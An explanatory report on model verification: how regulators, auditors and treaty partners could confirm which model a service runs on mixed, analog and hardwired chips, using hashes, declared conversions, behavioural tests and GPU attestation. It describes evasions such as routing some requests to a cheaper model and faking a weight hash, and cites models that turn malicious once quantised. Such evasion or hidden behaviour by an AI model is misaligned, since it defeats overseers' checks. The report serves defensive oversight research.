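# Verifying which AI model ran on mixed, analog and fixed-function chips

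## The question and the hardware

Model verification means checking which AI model produced a given output. The problem comes up whenever one party tests a model and another runs it. Suppose a regulator evaluates a company's model in March and clears it for release. In April the company opens a public service under the same name, and the regulator wants to know whether the service runs the model that passed. The regulator can't rely on the name, and a few test conversations aren't enough because two different models can answer ordinary questions in much the same way.

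A model consists of an architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, and weights, which are the numbers set during training. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output, and an accelerator is a chip built to do that arithmetic quickly. The prover, here the company, runs the hardware and makes a claim about it. The verifier, here the regulator, checks the claim.

The regulator could easily do the job by comparing the March file with the April file, but companies guard their weights. The usual substitute is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. A company can publish the hash of its weights on the day of the evaluation as a commitment, a value that binds the prover to data without revealing it. Anyone who later obtains a file can compute its hash and check whether it matches the published one.

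The hash can't establish which file the chips were using when a member of the public typed a question. A company could keep the evaluated file, whose hash matches, in storage and serve users a model that is cheaper to run. To rule that out, the verifier needs a link between the published hash and the physical machine. How hard that link is to make depends on the chip and on how much the verifier is willing to take on trust.

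### Who wants the check

The least suspicious verifier is probably an ordinary customer, who mostly worries about being overcharged. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) frames this as a statistical problem. Given a prompt x, the advertised model assigns a probability P(y|x) to each output y. The provider is honest if its system assigns the same probabilities, and has made a substitution if they differ for some of the prompts the customer sends. A typical substitution would replace a model with 70 billion weights with one from the same family with 8 billion, possibly by accident. A good test should rarely flag an honest provider, rarely miss a substitution, and keep working when the provider takes countermeasures.

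This definition suits a customer better than a regulator because it concerns outputs on the customer's own kind of prompt. A regulator who tested for help with weapons cares about rare prompts that ordinary customers never send, and two models could differ on those while agreeing on all others.

An outside auditor may see no more than a customer does. In the usual situation, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes it, users and external auditors see only a fixed interface and can check only after the fact. They don't control the prompts, how the system samples its answers, or the internal logs. Many published methods assume access that hosted services don't give. An auditor under contract to the company may get more access, but on the company's terms.

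A regulator can demand documents and punish false ones, so it can rely on a company's statements a little more than the auditor can. It may also be able to rely on the chip maker as a neutral third party. That works less well when the chip maker is also the prover, as with Google, which designs its own accelerators and serves its own models on them.

The most distrustful verifier is a state checking a rival state's compliance with a treaty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules such as one that powerful models go into wide deployment only after an evaluation of their risks to international security. They want verification that works even against a state determined to hide violations, and that doesn't expose anyone's models, data or code. They limit the problem to large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of AI chips running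 for several months, and divide it into four jobs:

- confirm that declared models and their outputs came about as claimed
- confirm that those models have the required properties, for instance by checking evaluation results
- account for all the use of known data centres
- establish that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips

The March-and-April question is part of the first job. A treaty partner needs all four jobs done, and may not trust the factory that made the chips. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually do this, but they expect that until research makes substantial progress, a determined state could get around the technical methods. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could provide some assurance sooner, though how much depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

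### One multiplication on five kinds of chip

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. A weight matrix W is a grid of weights, the input x is a list of numbers, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. A small example is enough to compare the hardware. If the rows of W are (2, 1) and (3, 5) and the input is (4, 2), the outputs are 2×4 + 1×2 = 10 and 3×4 + 5×2 = 22. A matrix in a real model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which is nearly 17 million weights, and the model multiplies by hundreds of such matrices to produce each word or word fragment.

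A GPU, or graphics processing unit, keeps the weights in memory separate from its arithmetic units. In data-centre GPUs this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. The GPU copies the weights from HBM into small stores near the arithmetic units, multiplies them by the inputs, adds the products and moves on to the next matrix. For the next word it fetches the same weights again. Because the weights are ordinary data, software with enough privileges can read them back exactly and hash them. It can also overwrite them, so a reading proves little about which weights the GPU uses later. By default the prover controls that software. Some GPUs therefore offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the chip that isolates code and data from the machine's owner, and attestation, a signed statement about what device and software are running.

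Google's TPU, or tensor processing unit, also has HBM but multiplies using a systolic array, a grid of small multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours. In a common arrangement, each multiplier holds one weight. The multiplier holding the 2 receives the input 4 and passes on 8. Its neighbour, holding the 1, receives the input 2, multiplies the two to get 2, adds the 8 and passes on 10. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* explains that the chip can therefore read data once and pass it through thousands of arithmetic units without constantly returning to memory. The weights still start out in HBM, and software with sufficient privileges can still read them back bit for bit.

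NPU (neural processing unit) is a looser name. Makers use it for small parts in phones and laptops, and Huawei uses it for its Ascend data-centre chips. Most NPUs also feed a dense block of multipliers from separate memory, so for reading back weights they resemble the TPU. The toy example comes out as 10 on all these chips, but a real model can give slightly different results on different chips, such as a GPU and a TPU, even when the weights match exactly. Real weights are fractions, which the chips round to 16 or 8 bits or fewer, and the chips may add the products in different orders, so rounding makes the last digits differ.

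GPUs and TPUs are von Neumann machines in the sense that they keep data in memory and fetch it to a separate processor. Non-von-Neumann chips combine memory and processor, which saves the time and energy of moving weights between them. These chips can be digital or analog.

A digital in-memory chip puts the arithmetic circuits inside or right beside the memory cells that hold the weights. The memory is usually SRAM, a fast kind found on the processor chip. The weights 2, 1, 3 and 5 stay where they are, the inputs arrive, and adders next to the cells produce 10 and 22. TechInsights' *D-Matrix Transforms SRAMS For AI* describes Nighthawk, an early test chip from the Californian company d-Matrix. Each in-memory unit multiplied inputs by a 64-by-64 block of weights, and eight units worked in parallel in each core. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix divides into 4,096 such blocks.

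The weights in a digital in-memory chip are still bits, so in principle they can be read exactly. Whether an outsider can read them depends on what access the maker has built in and who controls it. SRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so someone has to reload the weights from another copy, which a verifier might also want to examine.

An analog in-memory chip represents each weight by the conductance of a memory cell, which is how easily current passes through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, here 4 units and 2 units. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage across it, so the cell with conductance 2 carries 8 units of current and the cell with conductance 1 carries 2. Both cells feed the same output wire, where the currents add up to 10. On a second wire, currents of 12 and 10 add up to 22. A converter at the end of each wire turns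 the total current back into a digital number. Conductances can't be negative, so designers commonly use a pair of cells for each weight.

That number may come out as 9.9 on one run and 10.1 on the next. Reading the weights back has the same problem, because it requires measuring the conductances, and a cell that should hold a 2 might measure 2.03 today and 1.96 next week. Since a hash changes when any bit changes, the two measurements would have different hashes. The company can still hash the exact digital file it used to program the chip, but the chip computes with the conductances.

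The last kind of chip has the model built into its circuit. The manufacturer fixes the 2, 1, 3 and 5 in the silicon and its wiring, the inputs pass through, and 10 and 22 come out. The HC1 from Taalas, a Toronto start-up, works roughly this way. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, it holds the weights in mask ROM, a memory whose contents the factory sets permanently, and has SRAM for the conversation so far and for adapters. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering the base weights. An operator can't overwrite the base weights but can plug in a different card. The circuit is digital, so the stored values are exact, but they can be read out only if the designer provides a path for it. Taalas kept the detailed workings secret at launch, and The Next Platform's article doesn't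 describe such a path.

A service is heterogeneous when it uses several kinds of chip. Usually it sends one customer's request to a GPU and another's to a TPU. Two kinds of chip can also share the work on a single answer, and d-Matrix (2026) markets its current product, Corsair, for this use alongside GPUs. Evidence about the GPU alone then covers only part of the calculation.

### Which chips serve frontier models

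Frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, run mainly on GPUs and on systolic-array chips such as the TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates, tracks Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. Most of its estimates have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two. Nvidia sells the most prominent GPUs, but Google is not a minor player. On Epoch AI's figures Google held more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, because of its TPUs. Supply has grown fast since: Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, puts shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 TPUs, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's. (An H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit arithmetic of one Nvidia H100, a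 standard GPU of 2023 and 2024.)

The mix of chips inside each company matters more to a verifier than market shares. Google's Gemini runs on TPUs. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that Anthropic runs Claude on over a million Trainium chips and has arranged for up to a million TPUs. Anthropic has also agreed with AMD to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports about $800 billion of TPU and GPU contracts in the filing. It also cites an estimate that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Even a perfect check on every answer the public receives would therefore leave most of that spending unexamined. Such a check would be enough for the March-and-April question, but not for a treaty that also covers undeclared uses.

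OpenAI is moving the same way. It has long relied on Nvidia, and Martin's *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (2026) also lists it as an AMD customer. Peake says it uses Cerebras, whose processor is a single wafer-sized chip with large amounts of SRAM next to its arithmetic units. In October, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* cited one unnamed person as the source for a planned purchase of TPUs. *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal ifeng (凤凰网), also mentions that OpenAI plans to start using a chip it designed itself late in 2026. If these plans go ahead, a check that works only on Nvidia hardware would miss a growing part of OpenAI's service.

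Digital in-memory chips are early commercial products. d-Matrix announced in June 2026 that Corsair was in full production and that volume shipments to cloud companies and "frontier labs" would begin. Converge Digest says the design uses SRAM and no HBM. Shipping chips to a frontier lab does not mean the lab serves a flagship model on them, and Martin still counts d-Matrix among the smaller challengers.

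Hardwired chips are at a similar stage but have a large backer. The first HC1 carried Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, far below the frontier. In February, Taalas planned to have a frontier-class model running across a group of cards by the end of 2026. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reports that AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on November 17 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on later conditions. AMD intends to build systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs, which would put a hardwired model inside a heterogeneous service.

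Analog chips are the furthest from public use. Peake lists analog among the architectures in serious development but not among those with real deployment. Analog in-memory computing for frontier language models is still at the research stage.

Security research hasn't kept up with this variety. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, a 2025 survey by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, found that work on verifying accelerator security had concentrated on GPUs. TPUs had received little attention, although they were already running one of the world's main frontier models. Chips designed specifically for language models, such as those from Groq and SambaNova, were unexplored.

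## What counts as the same model

Suppose the regulator tested the model on Nvidia GPUs in March, and in April the company serves it from GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips. The company has probably converted the weights for at least some of those chips, so the April files differ from the March file even if nobody has cheated. Whether the public is getting the same model depends on what "same" means, and writers on verification use at least three meanings.

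### Three definitions

The strictest definition of the same model is identical bits. Under this definition, the file of weights a service runs, W′, is the same model as the reference file, W, when H(W′) = H(W), where H is a hash function. H is usually SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so files with matching hashes can be treated as identical. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes that a service attach a signed receipt containing the hash of its weights to every answer. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing. Tsyrulnikov warns that the hash alone doesn't prove the machine loaded or ran the file.

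Declared derivation lets the running file differ, provided it came from the reference weights by a conversion that the company has stated. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the converted file as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E).

T is the conversion, such as quantisation. The recipe θ sets, for instance, which matrices get 4 bits per weight and which get 6. C is the calibration data, which the converter uses to estimate which weights matter most. M covers the parts of the file that aren't weights, such as the template that formats conversations for the model. E is the environment, meaning the conversion software version, the compiler and the processor type. A verifier who has all of these can run T and compare the result's hash with that of the file in service.

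Equivalent behaviour ignores the files and compares outputs. Write P_ref(y|x) for the probability that the reference model answers prompt x with y, and P_run(y|x) for the service. They count as the same model when

E_{x∼π}[ d(P_ref(·|x), P_run(·|x)) ] ≤ ε.

Here π is a mix of prompts, d is a distance between two distributions, E is now an average over the prompts, and ε is the agreed tolerance. A simple choice for d is total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no output in common.

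Someone has to choose π, d and ε. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* both test for exact equality, which amounts to setting ε to zero. Taken literally, that would fail almost any honest service on mixed chips, because rounding shifts the probabilities slightly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) instead fits the tolerance to the hardware. It collects results from a pool of set-ups that the verifier accepts, such as different types of GPU, and flags a service whose results fall outside the pool's range. A more varied pool gives a dishonest provider more room to cheat without being flagged.

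These definitions differ on whether a company that serves an 8-bit copy of a 16-bit model without saying so is serving the same model. The copy wouldn't match Tsyrulnikov's hash, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* counts it as a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for auditing hosted models from their text, groups services that advertise 8-bit floating-point weights with ordinary honest services and puts 4-bit services in a special category. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* defines identity even more loosely, as a model's family and number of parameters, so a version with its safety training removed would count as the same model.

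### Hard cases

A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 4 GB at 4 bits. The two files have different hashes, so they fail the identical-bits test, but the smaller one can still qualify as a declared derivation of the larger one. Whether they behave alike depends on how the weights were converted. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Gemma 7B, a small Google model, answered 92.9% of a set of risky English prompts safely at full precision, and between 92.4% and 93.7% after four common conversions. After a fifth, 99.8% of its answers were unusable.

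That last failure is obvious, but others are harder to see. *Silent Alarm* (2026) measured how well models internally separate dangerous prompts from safe ones. Converting the models to 8 bits left this separation almost unchanged in all of them, but the effect of converting to 4 bits varied a lot between models. A declaration that a model was quantised is therefore too vague for a regulator to rely on.

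An adapter raises the opposite problem, because it changes the model's behaviour while the base weights still match. A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction, so the chip computes Wx + BAx, where B and A are thin matrices. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, B and A might typically hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the nearly 17 million in W. The hash of W stays the same however much B and A change the answers. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, conclude that a verifier has to measure both the base model and the adapter and bind the two measurements. They add that current attestation systems can't do this for services that combine models, adapters and prompt templates dynamically.

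The operator can also change the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before the user's text) or the sampling settings (which control how the service picks each word from the model's probabilities). *Q-resafe* (2025) found that a small change in one sampling setting got an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, past a safety constraint. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of problem configuration drift, in which the weights stay fixed while the prompts, filters, tools or routing around them change. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) documents a flagship model whose context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, grew from 1,048,576 tokens in preview to 1,310,720 in production.

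So the regulator has to decide whether the March approval covered a model or a whole system. Karvonen and colleagues check against a written specification that includes the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed. Tsyrulnikov leaves sampling settings to a future version of the receipts. *API-TAIL* deliberately counts a provider as honest if it runs the advertised model under any of a set of legitimate configurations, including ones with a default system prompt. That suits a customer worried about overcharging, but a regulator who approved a system because its prompt included instructions to refuse certain requests would want to know if that prompt had been removed.

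A router sends some requests to the reference model and the rest to a smaller one. If the reference model gets a share p of the requests, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* gives the mixture as

P_run = p·P_ref + (1 − p)·P_alt.

The total variation distance between the service and the reference is then (1 − p) times the distance between the smaller model and the reference. If the service diverts one request in ten to the smaller model, the measured distance is a tenth of what it would be if every request were diverted, and may fall below the tolerance. A hash check on the machine can also miss the diversion, because the right file is loaded and produces most of the answers. The verifier therefore has to check each answer. If the system that passed in March already had a router, the verifier also needs the hashes of all its models and the routing rule.

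Analog chips don't fit the file-based definitions, because the conductances they compute with have no stable hash. Programming the cells is a kind of conversion, but the result differs slightly each time and the cells drift afterwards, so a verifier who repeats it can't expect an exact match. Liu and Tsai define their check on digital files, as does Tsyrulnikov. The remaining option is to allow a tolerance on the conductances or outputs, but it isn't obvious what tolerance would be safe. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) cautions that even generic noise in the weights or intermediate results may weaken a model's safety behaviour.

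A chip that keeps learning while it runs is a harder case. A hash recorded in March no longer matches after the first update. To show that the current model derives from the March one, the company would have to declare every update since then, with the data behind it, and the verifier would have to replay them all. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) lists learning during operation as incompatible with checks that re-run samples of the work. Judged by equivalent behaviour, it could still count as the same model in April, but only until what it learned changed its behaviour significantly.

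### Too strict and too loose

The case against requiring identical bits is mostly practical. A company with four kinds of chip may need four or more versions of one model, and Spoczynski and Melara point out that each round of quantisation or fine-tuning requires a new measurement and a new signature. They say a typical production service may have to verify dozens of variants a day. In an extreme example from Liu and Tsai, two types of processor produced quantised files with different bytes because they used different codes for blocks of zeros, although every weight was numerically equal. A hash check would reject one of those files over a difference that doesn't matter.

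A more serious fault of equivalent behaviour, at least for safety, is that two models can pass as equivalent despite rare but dangerous differences. Two models could agree perfectly except on one ordinary prompt in a million, where they disagree completely. Their average total variation distance would be 0.000001, far too small to distinguish from the effects of rounding. An auditor who drew 10,000 ordinary prompts would have about a 1% chance of finding one where the models differ, and those could be the prompts about weapons. The auditor can test weapons prompts deliberately, but targeted tests cover only dangers somebody has thought of.

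The choice of distance can also hide differences. Gao and colleagues note that their distance can be zero for two different distributions, for instance if it measures only whether answers are correct. In 2024 they tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the reference weights. Some were further from the reference than an entirely different model would have been, so distance is a poor way to tell whether two models are the same.

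However, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and, after only 42 training steps, could usually detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia passages. If changes to a model tend to affect everything it does, a pair of models that differ only on rare prompts may be hard to produce. But this was ordinary fine-tuning by people who weren't trying to hide it, and the evidence on quantisation is less reassuring. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes earlier findings that quantisation can erase safety training while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, stays good. An auditor who looked only at ordinary text could miss this loss completely.

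### Checking a declared conversion

One possible solution is declared derivation, in which the company can convert its weights as it likes, so long as it says how and somebody repeats the conversion. Liu and Tsai tested whether this works for GGUF, a popular file format for quantised open models. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, of which 198 were usable, and looked for everything a third party would need to reproduce a file bit for bit. None of the 198 recorded all of it. For 148 of them, the original weights and calibration data were obtainable, and only the record of the software version and environment was missing.

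They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. They matched one by following the published descriptions, and seven on a standard x86 processor after supplying two missing details. One detail was the exact number format of each matrix, which the label "4-bit" doesn't specify. The other was a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it computes a×b + c. That small difference can make the converter choose a different scale for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers. Fixing the setting had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they checked. The eighth file came from an older software release, and they couldn't reproduce it with any of the six set-ups they tried.

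Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's calibration data from the same text and got values that differed by a median of about 0.006%, which was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. The company therefore has to hand over the exact calibration file.

The check can work if two conditions hold. First, someone other than the company must hold the full-precision weights. This is easy for Llama, but it would be a large concession for the companies behind Claude and Gemini. Second, the conversion must have only one correct result. Liu and Tsai showed this for one program running on ordinary processors, with models of up to 7 billion weights. They didn't test quantisation on GPUs or compilation for TPUs and Trainium, which matter more for frontier services. Where honest conversions can differ, the verifier has to allow a tolerance, and in their experiments a small, targeted change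 to the weights could stay within it and go undetected.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expired in October, describes a chain of signed records from the training data to the individual answer. The quantisation record holds the hashes of the original and quantised files, the method, the hash of the conversion tool and the error in each layer. The draft allows some error, but verifiers should reject files whose errors are too large. Of these proposals, it sets out declared derivation most fully, but Liu and Tsai object that a verifier on another platform can't work out from a tool's hash how to rebuild the tool.

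The declaration may be unnecessary. *Witness Overlap* (2026) infers from the weights alone which of two related open models descends from the other, and is mostly correct even after rounding to 8 bits. But descent is a weaker relation than derivation, because a fine-tuned model with its safety training removed also descends from the original.

Even a perfect re-derivation does not establish whether the reference model behaved well, or whether its good behaviour survived the conversion. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) cites work on models that are benign at full precision and malicious once quantised. Such a model, converted without tampering, would pass the check every time. A regulator who had evaluated only the 16-bit file would therefore need to evaluate the 4-bit file too.

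### What audit and treaty proposals ask for

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, auditors largely take the company's word. At the second, they use statistical signatures to confirm that the models they examined are "the same ones" the company deploys. In practice this means equivalent behaviour, but Brundage and colleagues don't define "same" or set a tolerance. At the fourth level, which they considered infeasible in January 2026, auditors would use hardware attestation and could inspect weights and deployment settings. Those checks would fit a standard of either identical bits or declared derivation, and the proposal doesn't specify which. An honest company with an 8-bit copy on some of its chips could pass at the second level and fail at the fourth without having changed anything.

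Under the treaty proposal by Baker and colleagues, each state declares its models and the others check the declarations. This is closest to declared derivation. The wording, that models "were generated as claimed", leaves open whether a 4-bit copy made for another chip is a new model that needs its own declaration and safety evaluation. If it isn't, a state could comply with the agreement's wording while deploying a version that nobody had tested.

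## What a GPU's attestation report proves

Even if the regulator and the company agree on what counts as the same model, and the regulator has the hash of every version the company may serve, the regulator must still link one of those hashes to the machines that serve the public. The most developed way to do this on GPUs uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), which can produce a signed report on the state of the hardware.

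A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a program and its data from whoever controls the computer. On servers, it is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that shares a physical machine with others. The operator of the physical machine, called the host, can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the host can't access. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In confidential mode, an H100 blocks the host from accessing a protected region of its memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the virtual machine.

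Chip makers designed TEEs for cloud customers who don't trust the cloud operator. A regulator, however, doubts the customer. That company chooses the program that runs inside the protected area, and isolation doesn't stop it from choosing the wrong model, so the regulator depends mainly on attestation.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

NVIDIA has published little about how its GPUs produce an attestation report. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents, driver code and experiments on an H100. The sequence is roughly this:

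1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into the chip's fuses and issues a certificate for it. Each chip has its own key, and nobody can change it afterwards.
2. When the GPU starts, code fixed in the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. Each piece then checks the next before starting it. This is secure boot.
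3. The GPU measures its firmware, which means computing hashes of it, and combines certain measurements with its fused secret to derive an attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number.
5. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
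6. The verifier checks the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware version. The GPU passes if every measurement matches an allowed value.

The nonce rules out an old report, since the GPU can't have signed the nonce before the verifier sent it. But the verifier relies on NVIDIA for the certificates, the list of revoked certificates and the reference values.

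NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items that an attestation result can contain for each GPU. They include the hardware model, the driver version, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is off and whether the measurements match. None concerns the AI model's weights or the application, so a company could load a different model onto the same GPU and get the same measurements.

### The CPU's half of the evidence

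A GPU isn't a complete TEE on its own, as Intel's guide to GPU attestation (2026) explains. The program that serves the model and the driver that controls the GPU both run on the CPU. The security company CENSUS tested H100 machines on Google Cloud and found that the GPU's report covers the firmware the driver loads but not the driver itself (*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, 2025). A verifier therefore needs evidence from the CPU to check the driver.

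On Intel machines, that evidence includes a measurement of the virtual machine's initial firmware and four registers that record further measurements during start-up and afterwards. It also has a 64-byte field that software in the virtual machine can fill with any data, usually a nonce or a hash. To use the measurements, a verifier has to know what values an honest machine would produce. CENSUS built its own system image from a standard version of Linux and correctly predicted the value of at least one of the registers. It could also reproduce the firmware measurement with a tool from Google, but Google doesn't publish the firmware's source code, so a match shows only that the machine started with Google's firmware.

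Joint attestation combines evidence from the CPU and the GPU. Intel's service, Trust Authority, checks the CPU's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA and returns one signed result. This combined service didn't yet work on Google Cloud when CENSUS ran its test in April 2025, so CENSUS linked the two sets of evidence manually. Its server created a new certificate and put the certificate's hash in the CPU's 64-byte field. The client then requested the GPU's evidence over a connection secured with that certificate, which confirmed that it was still connected to the virtual machine it had just checked.

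Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers of one of Google's confidential services can now have Intel verify the environment instead of Google. The checking still depends on chip makers, because even when Intel runs the GPU check locally, it gets the reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA.

### Four premises

To conclude from a valid attestation report that a particular model produced a particular output, a verifier needs four premises. The standard GPU report supports only part of this argument.

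| Premise | Standard GPU report | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| The signer is a genuine, uncompromised chip | Supports it, if nobody has extracted a key | Trust in the manufacturer, and physical security |
| The evidence includes a measurement of the weights | No support | Software that hashes the weights |
| The machine executed what it measured | Supports it for the GPU's firmware only | CPU attestation of the driver and server program, and assurance that nobody changed them later |
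| This output came from that execution | No support | A secure connection to the attested server, or a signed receipt for the answer |

### Adding the weights to the evidence

The obvious way to include the weights in the attestation is to have software in the confidential virtual machine hash them as they load. According to Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs, a CPU takes several minutes to hash a 100 GB model, which is awkward for a service that starts extra servers whenever demand rises. The CPU also hashes one copy of the weights while the GPU uses another, so someone could alter the weights after the CPU hashes them and before the GPU uses them.

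In October 2025, two groups published methods that remedy this by hashing the model on the GPU. Each step of ordinary SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so most of a GPU's thousands of arithmetic units would sit idle. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses a Merkle tree instead. It divides the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes the blocks in parallel, and then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains.

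Their fastest version of this was 11 to 269 times faster than a CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. The smallest speedup was with SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions, and the largest was with SHA-3, a newer function. GPT2-XL, the largest model they tried, took up to 26 seconds to hash on the CPU. With SHA-256, an A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, hashed it about 52 times faster than the CPU. Four types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical hashes, which would matter to a company that uses several types. But GPT2-XL has only 1.6 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. Spoczynski and Melara report that their own method cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds.

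A Merkle hash differs from a plain SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the company and the regulator would have to agree on the method when the company publishes its commitment in March. Gan and Ghodsi wanted to protect people from downloading tampered models, and they assume that whoever runs the check is honest. A dishonest company could run a program that prints the expected hash without reading the weights. The hashing program therefore has to be part of the software that the CPU measures, and the verifier has to know that the program actually hashes the weights. Spoczynski and Melara intend to do the hashing inside a TEE, but they say hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification will have to wait for TDX Connect, Intel's extension of TDX to devices such as GPUs.

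Some services publish their software measurements in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can edit without detection. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple's devices, uses such a log, and a device sends data only to servers that attest to running software listed in it. According to Lugani and Narjala, the service now extends to Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper. Such a log covers the weights only if the measured software contains them or their hash.

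*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, cautions that a software hash is meaningful only if it refers to something real, such as an audit or public code. The log stops an operator from secretly deploying a malicious build, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected it. For a closed model, the regulator's evaluation in March would have to serve as the audit, because the public can't inspect the weights.

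Encryption can also tie weights to machines. The owner of a model encrypts the weights, and a separate service releases the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. NVIDIA recommends this to companies whose models run on customers' premises. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a set-up in which someone must register the hash of the whole software image before the service will release a production key.

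In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an attempt to make this an open standard. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The machine asks a key broker for a single-use challenge, then returns attestation evidence from the CPU and, if necessary, the GPU. This evidence binds the challenge to a measurement of the running program and a key for the reply. If the certificates, signatures and measurements pass, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can open it. The owner can withdraw access later.

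OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on confidential AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the accompanying test suite pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. Passing them shows that the protocol's logic works as written, but a builder still has to test the real hardware.

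Even on real hardware, the standard solves a slightly different problem from the regulator's. An OPAQUE executive told Pogorelec that it "protects the model from the customer", so the party with the key is normally the model's owner. In the March-and-April case, the owner is the company under inspection. It could release the key for the approved weights to an approved machine and run other weights elsewhere. A record of the release would show that a particular machine could decrypt the approved model, but not which model answered a member of the public.

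### From measured weights to an answer

Start-up measurements describe a machine as it was when it started. If the company keeps administrator access to its own virtual machine, it may be able to change what runs there afterwards without changing these measurements. The measured software therefore has to block that access, as NVIDIA's validated configuration does by disabling remote login and providing no administrator shell.

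The GPU's own defences protect it against the host. Gu and colleagues tried to read every control register that an H100 exposes to the host, in normal mode and then in confidential mode. In confidential mode, only 1,042 fields, or 0.02% of the total, returned anything other than zero or an error. They couldn't work out what every one of these fields does, because NVIDIA doesn't document them, and they asked NVIDIA to explain why the fields need to stay visible.

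The user can tie an answer to the attested machine by using an encrypted connection that only that machine can complete. Google released open-source software for this in June 2026. As Lugani and Narjala describe it, the user's application checks the server's attestation while setting up the connection, then sends a prompt that only the attested server can decrypt. The answer comes back over the same connection.

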